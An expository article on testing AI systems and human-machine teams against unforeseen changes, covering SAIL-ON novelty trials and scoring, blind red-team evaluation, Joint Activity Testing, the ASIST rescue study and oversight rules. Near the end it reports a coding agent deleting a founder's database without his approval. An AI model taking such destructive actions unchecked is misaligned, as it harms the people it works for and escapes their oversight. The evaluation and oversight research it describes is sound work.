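The percentages in the nursing study showed how likely a patient was to need emergency attention, but not how reliable that estimate was. A display could show both, for example "5% risk, but this patient is unlike those in the training data". The warning might have made nurses look again at the misleading cases, though only if the algorithm had been wrong because those patients differed from the ones it was trained on.

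### Dialogue

Dialogue can reveal information that a score cannot. The photographer can tell the pilot program about the smoke, and the navigator can explain why this target matters more than the next three. Dialogue is therefore the only one of these approaches that might show which kind of conflict the team has.

Interactive explanations have had mixed results in experiments. Liu and colleagues tested explanations that let people change the details of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. Participants often found the AI's help more useful, but their decisions did not improve. When predicting reoffending, participants with interactive explanations were more likely to focus on features such as age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Being able to question the machine may have made them more confident in views they already had.

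Matthews and colleagues found that the talking robot in their simulation also did harm, but they cite studies of physical robots in cooperative settings where inner speech had positive effects. In an air traffic control simulation, people were more likely to accept recommendations from artificial agents that seemed more human and had a lower rank. A machine that disagrees with people may therefore work better in a junior role than as an equal. The results could also differ because of how often the machine disagreed, since constant disagreement would strain most partnerships.

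Intelligence analysts use structured methods to compare rival explanations. One analyst may have to argue against the favoured explanation, or two teams may build competing cases from the same evidence. A human-machine team could assign the machine one of these roles, and people might then take its disagreement less personally because disagreeing would be part of its job. These methods take time, so they suit an investigation after a mission better than a decision in flight.

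Dialogue also starts too late if the person has already adopted the machine's view. A team can guard against this by having the person record a judgement before seeing the machine's. In the worked example, this would keep all 50 disagreements about novel cases visible, including the 35 in which only the person is right. Recording a judgement first would slow down every decision, so a hospital might require it only for some patients. The nurse would also still need a good reason to stick to the first judgement after seeing the machine's.

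## Testing AI systems on novelty they have not been told about

The example about when to side with the machine used an assumed accuracy of 50% in novel cases. With a real system, somebody has to measure that accuracy, preferably before the team meets anything novel. This is difficult because test designers can only include changes that someone has thought of, and Holder and colleagues describe true open-world tasks as those nobody has considered yet.

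Evaluators can partly get around this problem because novelty depends on the assumptions of the agent facing it. A change that an evaluator has planned for months can still be novel to an agent if the agent's developers did not expect it. Evaluators therefore have to keep the change secret from the developers.

### Keeping designers and evaluators apart

Before SAIL-ON, the people who designed an agent often evaluated it too. Someone who plans to test a Monopoly program by tripling the rents will probably build it to check the rents, perhaps without meaning to. Passing that test is weak evidence of how the program would handle a change its designer did not anticipate.

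SAIL-ON's firewall hid the evaluation teams' novelties, and their schemes for generating them, from the design teams. The programme also required each agent to work in several domains, because someone building an agent for a single game can guess which rules an evaluator might change. By the end of the programme, every agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and a separate military domain.

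Some domains were interactive, such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, and others were perceptual, such as recognising images or human activities. Holder and colleagues found that the two kinds differ fundamentally. A Minecraft agent can investigate a change by trying things out, and it gets feedback from every action. An image classifier can't do this, so it needs feedback from outside, for example by requesting correct labels for some unfamiliar images.

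### How a trial works

Pinto, Renz and colleagues describe the test procedure in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*. An instance is one attempt at the task, such as a level of Angry Birds or a game of Monopoly.

1. Before the trial, the agent learns the ordinary version of the task. So does a baseline agent, which is competent but has no machinery for novelty.
2. The trial starts with ordinary instances. The agent attempts each one once, in a fixed order, and does not know how many there will be.
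3. The evaluators make a change without announcing it, and the change stays in place for the rest of the trial.
4. After each instance, the evaluators record the agent's score and its estimate of the probability that a change has occurred. An estimate above the agent's chosen threshold counts as an alarm.
5. At the end, the evaluators reset the agent to its initial state, so that it carries nothing it has learned into the next trial.

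The evaluators run many trials and vary when the change comes, so that designers can't program an agent to report a change at the usual moment. In Pinto and colleagues' demonstration, two agents each faced 18 changes to Angry Birds, with 50 trials per change. Each trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 altered ones.

The procedure assumes that agents know each trial contains only one change. This makes detection easier than in deployment, where months may pass without a novelty and then several may occur at once.

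### Scoring detection

SAIL-ON used three measures of detection:

- Correctly detected trials are the share of trials in which the agent raises an alarm after the change and none before it.
- False positives are the share of trials with at least one alarm before the change.
- Delay is the average number of altered instances that pass before the alarm. It covers only correctly detected trials.

Accuracy, the share of instances that an agent correctly labels as normal or altered, can be a misleading measure of novelty detection. Suppose a trial has 20 normal games followed by 80 altered ones. An agent that reports novelty in every game is right about all 80 altered games, so its accuracy is 80%. Another agent reports no novelty until it has played 40 altered games, then reports it in every later game. Its accuracy is only 60%, even though it is the only agent that detected the change.

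Pinto and colleagues found the same problem in their results. One agent had an accuracy of 16% on a change it never correctly detected. The other agent had an accuracy of 14% on a different change, even though it correctly detected that change in 54% of trials with no false alarms.

A single early alarm spoils a whole trial, however well the agent does afterwards. Pinto and colleagues justify this by pointing out that an agent that raises an alarm too soon cannot know how many ordinary instances remain, so one false alarm is as bad as another. The formulas for their measures do not depend on the number of ordinary instances, as they claim, but the scores an agent can expect do. An agent with a 2% chance of a false alarm in each game has a 67% chance of getting through 20 ordinary games without one, but almost no chance of getting through 1,000. People who will work with a machine for months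 would learn more from its number of false alarms per week.

The delay can also mislead when one agent detects more changes than another. Suppose one agent detects only the 10 most obvious changes in 100 trials, after an average of 2 games. A second agent detects those 10 equally fast, plus 80 subtler changes after an average of 20 games. The second agent's average delay is 18 games, so it appears slower although it is better. Pinto and colleagues generally prefer the agent that detects more changes.

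### Scoring performance

SAIL-ON used two ratios to measure how well an agent performs after a change:

reaction performance = agent's score after the change / baseline's score before it

task improvement = agent's score after the change / (agent's score after it + baseline's score after it)

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 40% after it, while the tested agent wins 60% after it. The agent's reaction performance is 60/80, or 0.75, so it does three-quarters as well as a competent agent did in ordinary conditions. Its task improvement is 60/(60 + 40), or 0.6. A score above 0.5 means the agent did better than the baseline after the change.

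Reaction performance is hard to interpret on its own because a change can alter what any agent could achieve. If a storm halves the best possible score, even a perfect agent may get only about 0.5. Pinto and colleagues call a change that lowers the best possible score a hazard and one that raises it a bonus. With a bonus, an agent can score above 1 without adapting. Task improvement avoids this problem by comparing two agents under the same change, but it doesn't show how well either one did. The table also includes a case in which both agents almost always fail, and two results from HYDRA's tests in the military simulator, scored here by how often it destroyed the target.

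| Case | Baseline before (%) | Baseline after (%) | Agent after (%) | Reaction performance | Task improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial recovery | 80 | 40 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Both almost always fail | 80 | 4 | 6 | 0.075 | 0.6 |
| HYDRA, longer missile range | 100 | 0 | 9 | 0.09 | 1 |
| HYDRA, tougher target | 100 | 0 | 64 | 0.64 | 1 |

An agent that wins 6% of games when the baseline wins 4% has the same task improvement as one that wins 60% when the baseline wins 40%. When the baseline scores nothing, any success gives the maximum of 1. A commander would want to know whether HYDRA destroys the target 9% or 64% of the time, which task improvement does not show.

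One of the changes in Pinto and colleagues' demonstration shows why evaluators need several measures. One agent correctly detected the change in 84% of trials but scored no points after it. The other detected it in every trial, after about eight levels on average. By the end of the trials, this second agent had a task improvement of 0.74, which means it was scoring nearly three times as much as the baseline. However, over all the altered levels it scored only about 14% of what the baseline had scored before the change. Part of that loss was unavoidable because the change was a hazard.

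Neither ratio measures how much the agent's own performance fell after the change. In the first example, an agent that won 60% of its games both before and after the change would also get 0.75 and 0.6. The evaluators record the agent's score throughout the trial, so they can also report its score from before the change.

SAIL-ON calculated both ratios over all the altered instances and over the first 10% of them, and also calculated task improvement over the last 10%. The early figures are the most relevant for a drone crew with seven minutes to deal with a fault, because a piloting program that recovers after 90 attempts would not recover in time.

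Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Pinto and colleagues originally defined reaction performance as the agent's score divided by the sum of the two scores. By that definition, the agent in the first example would get 60/(80 + 60), or 0.43, instead of 0.75.

### Blind tests and systems that improve

In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (2024), Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, three of whom had led SAIL-ON teams, propose making such tests normal practice. They divide open-world learning into three forms. A weak system can detect an unexpected change, a semi-strong one can characterise it, and a strong one can adapt to it as it happens.

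An agent can have the highest of these abilities without the lower ones, even though the names suggest that each builds on the last. The Monopoly agent, for example, did well on rearranged boards despite its low detection rate there. Giving each system a separate score for each ability would be clearer. Separate scores are especially important for a system whose human teammates depend on its reports.

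*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Cohen, 2024) explains proposals for evaluating AI systems, based on an interview with Mayank Kejriwal. A red team, separate from the blue team that builds the system, should design the tests and keep them secret. For example, if the developers of a self-driving car had prepared it for squirrels, the red team might put a chicken in front of it on a city street.

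Kejriwal compares this with blind clinical trials. His main concern is benchmark overfitting, in which developers, consciously or not, build systems to suit a test they know. He acknowledges that DARPA has used similar methods but considers them neither widespread nor strict enough. He wants conferences, reviewers and funding bodies such as the US National Science Foundation to require them, just as funders already require data management plans.

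Requiring every AI system to be tested on undisclosed novelty would be expensive. SAIL-ON needed six evaluation teams for ten design teams, and a small university laboratory could not pay for its own red team. Sharing red teams among many groups would be more practical.

Kejriwal and colleagues also argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning it gets better at handling adverse events by going through them, as the immune system does. The SAIL-ON procedure can't measure this, because it resets the agent after every trial. An evaluator could instead take an agent through a series of different novelties without resetting it, then compare its performance on the last one with a fresh copy's. In *Position*, Jin and Lee (2025) make the related argument that static tests of AI safety have serious limitations, including in the range of scenarios they cover. They call for changes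 in how researchers measure and benchmark safety over the long term.

### Predicting how hard a novelty will be

Suppose an agent recovers from 60% of the novelties in one year's test and 80% in the next year's. It may have improved, or the second set may have been easier. To tell the difference, evaluators need a way to measure difficulty that does not depend on the agent's own results.

SAIL-ON's evaluators labelled their novelties easy, medium or hard, but the labels did not always match the results. The Monopoly agent, for example, won more games with hard changes to the board or the colour sets than with easy ones.

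Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, tried to measure the complexity of the domain first. They separate intrinsic complexity, which is there whatever agent is acting, from extrinsic complexity, which depends on the agent and its skills. A large rock in the path, for instance, is a problem for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a robot bulldozer. They then estimate three properties:

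- Dimensionality is the size of the problem, such as the number of states the world can be in.
- Sparsity is how rare successful strategies are.
- Diversity is how varied the relevant information is, which they often measure by entropy.

To calculate the dimensionality of the pole-balancing game, they divide the cart's position into 100 possible values, its speed into 10, the pole's angle into 100 and its rotation speed into 10. That makes 100 × 10 × 100 × 10 = 1,000,000 states. Since other games have far more states, they use the number of zeros as the dimensionality, which is 6 for this game. It is 24 for a three-dimensional version with a moving ball, 60 for a Minecraft task of making a pogo stick, and about 80 for Monopoly.

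These measures distinguish one game from another, but they barely register a harmful change within a game. The researchers raised gravity in the pole-balancing game from 9.8 to 250 metres per second squared, far beyond the changes that had done no harm in Boult and colleagues' tests. This roughly halved a learning program's average performance.

| | Ordinary game | Game with high gravity | Three-dimensional game |
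|---|---|---|---|
| Action sequences that succeed (%) | 11.7 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| Entropy of the observations | 20.6 | 17.6 | 100.0 |

The share of successful sequences barely changed, and the entropy fell, which would suggest that the high-gravity game is slightly less complex. The number of possible states stayed the same, because stronger gravity adds no new positions or speeds.

An earlier paper by Doctor and colleagues helps explain why complexity and difficulty can differ. Adding a boulder to a maze makes it more complex because it then contains one more kind of object, but the boulder may block wrong turns and make the way out easier to find. A self-driving car operates in a far more complex world than a chess program, yet driving forward one yard is much easier than beating a good chess player.

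Evaluators can also measure difficulty by testing agents of different sizes. In the pole-balancing game, programs needed more layers of artificial neurons to reach a given level of performance when gravity was stronger than in training. This method ranks changes by difficulty, but only for that kind of program and only after someone has run it on each change. Doctor and colleagues leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder. Holder and colleagues say there is still no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. For now, the best available guide is how much each change reduces the baseline's score.

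### Objections to designed novelty

Secrecy makes the results hard to check, because a reviewer who doesn't know what the evaluators changed cannot judge whether the change was fair or new to the agent. Secrecy also makes the results harder to learn from, as the Monopoly agent's designers found. Holder and colleagues acknowledge the problem for reviewers but consider the secrecy essential.

The two aims conflict less if the secrecy is temporary. Researchers who run clinical trials register their methods in advance so that nobody can change them to suit the results. Evaluators of AI systems could similarly deposit their novelties with an independent body before the test and publish them afterwards. They would then need new novelties for the next test, which adds to the cost.

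Another objection is that games are much simpler than the places where people use AI. A Monopoly program receives an exact description of the board, but a drone has to act in limited time on data from noisy sensors. Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, argues that partially open test worlds may lead researchers to focus on skills that suit a specific problem, and that only a fully open world can test intelligence. But in a fully open world, evaluators could not repeat a trial 50 times or be sure that only one thing had changed. Xu accepts that limited worlds are still useful if researchers examine the assumptions behind their systems.

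Games are therefore a reasonable way to compare methods, but they can't show that a system is ready for deployment. For example, when missile range increased, HYDRA destroyed the target far more reliably in a simple simulator than in a realistic one.

A more basic problem is that software for generating novelties produces families of related changes. The firewall hid which change would come, but SAIL-ON's designers knew the domains and the eight types of novelty, so they could prepare for the general form of a change without knowing its details. Repeating trials does not solve this problem. In Pinto and colleagues' demonstration, each agent completed 900 trials, but these covered only 18 changes to one game. Running 50 trials per change gives a good estimate of how an agent handles those changes, but little evidence of how it would handle a different one.

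Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that machine learning largely overlooks robustness to unforeseen kinds of events. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished calculable risks from uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability. If a generator picks at random from 200 changes, an agent's success rate is a fair estimate of its chance of handling the next one. Deployment has no such list of possible changes, so nobody can make that estimate for it.

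This objection limits what a good result can prove, but a bad result is still informative. An agent that can't cope with upside-down gravity in a familiar game is unlikely to be reliable when something stranger happens. Evaluators can make a good result stronger evidence by hiding an entire type of novelty from the designers, or by having a second group create changes by a different method.

### Extending the tests to language-model agents

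Most tests of language models already separate designers from evaluators, because university researchers test models that companies have built. But it is hard to list in advance everything a language-model agent depends on, since its tasks and tools vary so much. AGNI, the system Singh and colleagues used to alter command-line tasks, does not require such a list because it starts from solutions that have worked, although it can only break assumptions it finds in those solutions.

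SAIL-ON's ratios need some adjustment for these agents. In Singh and colleagues' main tests, the average success rate after the changes divided by the rate before them is 53/84, or 0.63. This ratio resembles reaction performance, but its baseline is the same agents' success rate before the changes, so it shows how much their performance fell.

Task improvement is harder to calculate, because a general-purpose language model has no obvious baseline, meaning a version without machinery for handling novelty. A program that repeated the original solution would not work as one, because it would always score zero in these tests, so any agent that succeeded even once would get the maximum of 1.

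*AdaExploreBench* (2026), a test published in October, is closer to a SAIL-ON trial because the change comes partway through. Agents must explore an environment to discover its hidden rules, without a set task to guide them. The rules then change without notice, and an agent can detect this only when its actions stop having the same results. *AdaExploreBench* tested eight language models and concluded that current agents are still limited at both exploring and adapting.

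Once a test is public, it can end up in the text and code that developers collect from the internet to train their models. Developers can also deliberately produce practice material in the same format, as some suspect happened with ARC-AGI-3. Keeping the test private only partly solves this, because evaluators who run a company's model over the internet have to send the test to the company's computers, and may have to rely on the company's promise not to keep it.

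A generator can produce new tasks for every test, but developers can also train on its output. Singh and colleagues trained the small model this way, and it improved on new altered tasks. The model may have learned to check its assumptions, which would help it in many situations, or it may have become familiar with the kinds of change that AGNI makes. Testing it on changes that another group designed in secret would help show which.

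## Testing people and machines together

Blind novelty tests show how an AI system copes on its own, but not how people will cope with it. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, advise US military testers that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowing its individual members. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) adds that many military systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check whether people manage to do so. Testers also often ignore the possibility that a person will overrule the machine when it is right.

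### Why separate scores are not enough

Suppose a person gets 80 out of 100 cases right and a machine gets 90 right. If they never make a mistake on the same case, exactly one of them is right in 30 cases. A team that always chose the right answer in those cases would score 100, and one that always chose the wrong answer would score 70. If the person instead also gets all ten of the machine's wrong cases wrong, their separate scores are the same, but the team's score must be between 80 and 90.

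The team could even score below 70. These figures assume that the team gets right every case that both members would get right alone, but a machine that interrupts at a bad moment can cause a mistake in an easy case.

Testing the team as a whole solves this problem, but a single team score can still mislead. Suppose 10 cases in 1,000 are emergencies of an unusual kind:

| | Ordinary cases right (of 990) | Unusual emergencies right (of 10) | All cases right (of 1,000) |
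|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 792 | 9 | 801 |
| Person with machine | 891 | 2 | 893 |

The machine raises the overall score from about 80% to 89%, but missed emergencies rise from one to eight. If a missed emergency does as much harm as 50 ordinary mistakes, total harm doubles.

A trial with randomly chosen cases would probably not reveal how a human-machine team handles unusual emergencies. Each person can work through only a few cases, whereas testers usually need many to evaluate an AI system. If about one case in a hundred is an unusual emergency and each person judges ten random cases, only about one person in ten will see an emergency.

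### Joint Activity Testing

Researchers at Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing to deal with both problems. According to Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, it measures how well people and machines perform together as their task becomes more challenging. A test has four steps:

1. Testers choose cases from the team's own field, ranging from routine to very difficult.
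2. They make sure that the machine does well on some cases, moderately on others and badly on the rest.
3. People work on the cases with and without the machine.
4. Testers report performance across the whole range instead of averaging it.

The nursing study, in which misleading predictions made nurses' judgement much worse, used this method. *Joint Activity Testing*, a 2021 notice from the university's cognitive engineering laboratory (CSEL), mentions the method's use in four fields.

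Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page promoting the method to industry, describes plotting the results to reveal brittleness, meaning that performance collapses in critical cases. Two invented teams show what such a plot adds. The figures are percentages of cases handled correctly at five levels of difficulty:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
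|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 90 | 88 | 85 | 80 | 72 | 83 |
| Team B | 98 | 97 | 96 | 84 | 40 | 83 |

The averages are equal, but Team B is brittle. Morey and Rayo also want testers to be able to extrapolate to untested cases. Team A would probably do a little worse at a sixth level, while Team B might be almost useless. Extrapolation is reasonable if the next case is a harder version of the last, such as thicker smoke, but it is much less reliable for a new kind of event, which may not fit on the scale.

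Testers also need to decide for whom a case is difficult. The misleading predictions harmed nurses' judgement even in cases that unaided nurses found easy. A scale based only on how hard people find the cases would have rated these as safe.

The method's developers propose three rules in AI Frontiers:

- Test AI together with people. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will benefit from it or recover from its mistakes.
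- Include challenging cases in which the AI excels, struggles and fails, and consider each group separately.
- Don't rely on patches alone. Every test misses some weaknesses, and a patch can create new ones, so evaluations should focus on helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

The rule about patches is the most relevant to novel situations, because developers cannot patch a failure they have not seen. It is also the hardest to follow, since the nurses did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong.

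The developers admit that their method is slow and expensive compared with automated tests and takes considerable planning and expertise. The nursing study needed 462 people to produce 4,620 judgements, while software could collect that many from a model without recruiting anyone. The developers are building software and writing a simplified guide to make testing easier.

They also report that every test so far has revealed significant vulnerabilities. This suggests that such weaknesses are common, but it doesn't show that the method can distinguish safe teams from unsafe ones.

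Joint Activity Testing does not by itself show what a machine will do in a novel situation, because the testers choose the cases. Testers could combine it with blind novelty tests by recording the machine's output after a hidden change and then giving that output to people, so that any mistakes people see are ones the machine really made.

### Perturbation testing

The nurses judged separate historical cases, whereas a drone crew may have to deal with a fault during a mission. Testers can study how a team responds by introducing a perturbation while it is working.

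The perturbation should break an assumption that the team's work depends on. Testers can change the environment, remove information or make the machine fail, and each tests something different. Drone crews, for example, got better over time at overcoming display failures but not failures of the pilot. The perturbation also has to be moderately difficult, because testers can't compare teams if all of them overcome it or none do.

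The unexpected event should come after the team has settled into a routine, at a time that varies between teams. Testers also need some teams that do not experience the event. Suppose teams rescue ten people in the five minutes before their map fails and six in the five minutes after. If teams with a working map also slow down, from ten to eight, because they have already found the easiest victims, the failure reduced rescues by two, not four.

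Repeating an unexpected event makes it less surprising. A crew that has met a fault in each of three missions will probably start the fourth by looking for one. If a fault occurs in only one mission in four, the crew can't be sure whether to expect one, but testers then need 200 missions to observe 50 faults. At 40 minutes per mission, that takes 133 hours, compared with 33 hours if every mission has a fault.

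In a cheaper design, testers count only each team's first fault as a surprise and use later faults to measure learning. Thirty teams then provide 30 surprises, however many missions they complete. Testers could also warn half the teams that something will go wrong, which would show how much it helps to expect trouble. Even a first fault is less surprising in an experiment than at work, because participants know that researchers are studying them.

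The National Academies report cites a measurement method by Gorman and colleagues that tracks the people and the machine before, during and after an unexpected event. The committee considered it promising but wanted more research to validate such methods. Wojton and colleagues recommend measuring what the team is capable of, how its members interact and what they achieve. Mission results alone can hide a weakness, because a mission can succeed even when a person or machine performs poorly.

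Testers might record when somebody first mentions the problem, when the team first does something useful about it, and when performance returns to normal. They should also record what the team neglected in the meantime, because a crew has not recovered well if it saves one photograph by abandoning the next three targets.

### ASIST: AI advisers in a simulated rescue

DARPA, which funded SAIL-ON, also ran ASIST (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), a four-year programme to make AI better at helping human teams work together. ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) reports that Arizona State University collected data from 1,160 games.

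*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 113 teams of three searched a partly collapsed building in Minecraft. The medic identified victims' injuries, the engineer cleared rubble, and the transporter could detect victims from outside a room. The medic and a teammate both had to stand near a critically injured victim to stabilise them.

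Each team completed two missions. According to *TRIBE* (2026), each mission had two minutes of planning followed by 15 minutes of play. Falling rubble blocked parts of the building during the first mission, and the shared map stopped working during the second.

Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser, and 84 had one of six AI programs. The AI advisers could see everything the players did and saw, but did not know in advance where the victims were. They could only send text messages.

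Before the missions, the researchers estimated each team's potential from questionnaires and tests that the players completed. AI advisers had a strong positive effect on the results of low-potential teams, possibly because these teams had more room to improve. Bendell and colleagues combined the results of the six programs, so the finding does not show which kind of adviser helped.

Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, looked at the advisers' messages instead. They compared the share of each type of message with the team's score in the second mission:

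| Type of message | Share of all messages (%) | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information, such as where a victim is | 3 | 0.32 |
| Updating the team on the mission's progress | 7 | 0.25 |
| Encouragement and praise | 30 | −0.24 |

One adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. The correlations do not prove that such messages distracted people, though this is plausible. Advisers may have sent more encouragement to teams that were already doing badly. The six programs also behaved differently, so a program that gave better advice in general might just have sent less encouragement. The three results are not independent either, because a larger share of encouragement leaves a smaller share for information.

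Both analyses use whole-mission results, so they do not show how well teams coped with the rubble or the map failure. A team could have earned its higher score before the map stopped working. All teams also faced the two events in the same order, so comparing the events could not separate their difficulty from the effect of practice.

ASIST also disrupted the players' surroundings but did not deliberately make the AI advisers fail. It therefore provides some evidence that AI can help a team in a mission with unexpected events, but little evidence about what happens when an event also misleads the AI.

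### Tracing failures before a trial

Trials with people usually happen late in development, when changes are difficult. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose looking for failures while the system is still a design. They treat the person and the machine as each repeating a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The cycles may run at different speeds, and they meet wherever one member's action becomes something the other observes. The analysis has five steps:

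1. Draw a diagram of everything the person and the machine do.
2. Mark each point where one passes something to the other.
3. Check each point against a general list of possible failures.
4. Rewrite the relevant failures in terms of the particular task.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

In the third step, analysts ask whether the machine's output is accurate, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether it gives the same answer to the same input. They ask how it responds to small changes, handles uncertainty, and behaves just outside the conditions its designers planned for. They also ask whether people might use the output in ways the designers did not intend, or stop using it.

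Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. A pilot unexpectedly asks to land, and the controller cannot understand the system's recommendation. The analysts trace the problem back to two possible causes. The data may be at the edge of what the system can handle, or small changes in the data may keep altering the recommended sequence. The analysts also trace the problem forward and find that the controller may start ignoring the system or follow its recommendations without understanding them.

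Some designs stop a failure from spreading. Suppose a warning light turns red when a reading falls below 50% and green when it rises above 50%. If the reading wavers between 49% and 51%, the light keeps changing and the operator may stop paying attention. If the flickering signal instead feeds another unstable program, the instability may get worse. Designers can prevent the flickering by having the light turn red only below 45% and green again only above 55%.

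The method is plausible, but Larwood and colleagues demonstrate it only on an invented example and do not show that it predicts the failures of real teams. They also acknowledge that it can be difficult to detect when a system is reaching the limits of the conditions it was planned for, and a warning about novelty would depend on detecting this.

Designers can also do a more general check using the 14 guidelines in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025). The guidelines are for technology that helps a team detect events, make sense of them, adapt, see other perspectives and coordinate.

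### Failures that build up over time

In their example, Larwood and colleagues trace a failure through one decision and consider how people might react if it keeps happening. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, cover a longer period, from the first division of tasks through everyday interaction and feedback to long-term adoption. They sort the risks identified in earlier research into six groups: misplaced trust, mental burden, unclear accountability, loss of skill, conflicting goals, and anxiety or stress.

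Their main claim is that these problems cause one another. For example, checking a machine's output takes effort, so tired people may check less and trust the machine too much. Relying on it for months can weaken their skills, which makes them depend on it more.

A remedy for one problem can worsen another. If a hospital adds detailed explanations to stop nurses from accepting wrong predictions, overloaded nurses might skip the explanations and accept even more wrong predictions. Making people think before they accept an answer could reduce misplaced trust but increase their workload and frustration.

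Errors can also spread between machines when one program's output is the next one's input. A chain of five programs that are each right 95% of the time will be right only about 77% of the time if their errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

Ahmed and colleagues say that the strength and direction of the links they propose are largely untested. The taxonomy is a useful list of things to look for, but a manager could not use it to predict which problem will follow from another or how soon.

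### Combining analysis, trials and incident records

Analysts can consider events too dangerous to stage, such as two aircraft receiving the same landing slot. They can also consider slow changes, such as loss of skill, which an afternoon's trial would miss. And they can start before the machine exists. But they can only trace failures they think of, and they have to guess how people will react.

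Trials replace some of those guesses with evidence. The experiments found no evidence that encouragement helped the rescue teams or that annotations protected nurses from misleading predictions, though a reasonable analyst might have expected either. Unlike diagrams, trials also show how large an effect is.

It therefore makes sense to analyse first, use the results to choose cases and perturbations for the trial, and correct the analysis afterwards. If people fail in a way the diagram does not include, the analysts can add that failure to the diagram and look for the same weakness elsewhere in the design.

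Records of real incidents can reveal failures that neither analysts nor testers thought of. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents and found 12 kinds of failure between people and AI agents. All 12 occurred whether people took part in each of the agent's decisions or let it work alone, but the consequences differed. In July 2025, for example, a Replit coding agent deleted a company founder's database, and he found out only afterwards. He might have stopped it if the agent had needed his approval for each command.

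The same model can therefore fail differently depending on how much it does between human checks. A trial in which people approve every action is weak evidence about a product that will work unsupervised for an hour. Incident records often omit what the person could see or do at the time. They also do not count the times nothing went wrong, so they cannot show how often a failure occurs.

### What oversight rules require

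Neither of the two best-known sets of rules on human oversight explicitly requires testing the team under unexpected events. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is voluntary. It advises organisations to define people's roles in overseeing AI, to assess and document how that oversight works, and to check that a system can fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. An organisation could do all this with a team trial, but it could also test the machine alone and review its oversight procedures on paper.

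The EU AI Act sets legal requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, override its output, and stop it. Other articles require providers to test the system and require its users to assign oversight to competent people.

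The developers of Joint Activity Testing object that both documents call for human oversight without examining how AI shapes people's decisions. This is slightly unfair to Article 14, which says that overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But people can be aware of the tendency and still not resist it. A trial would be good evidence that oversight is effective, and a regulator might ask a provider for such evidence, but the article does not specify a trial.

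An amending law has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Hospitals already use such devices. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* describes a hospital in western Romania that has used AI since September 2024 to monitor patients and alert nurses when a patient's condition may be getting worse. The hospital treats the system as high-risk and has written its own procedure for using it. By August 2028, its nurses could have used the system for almost four years.
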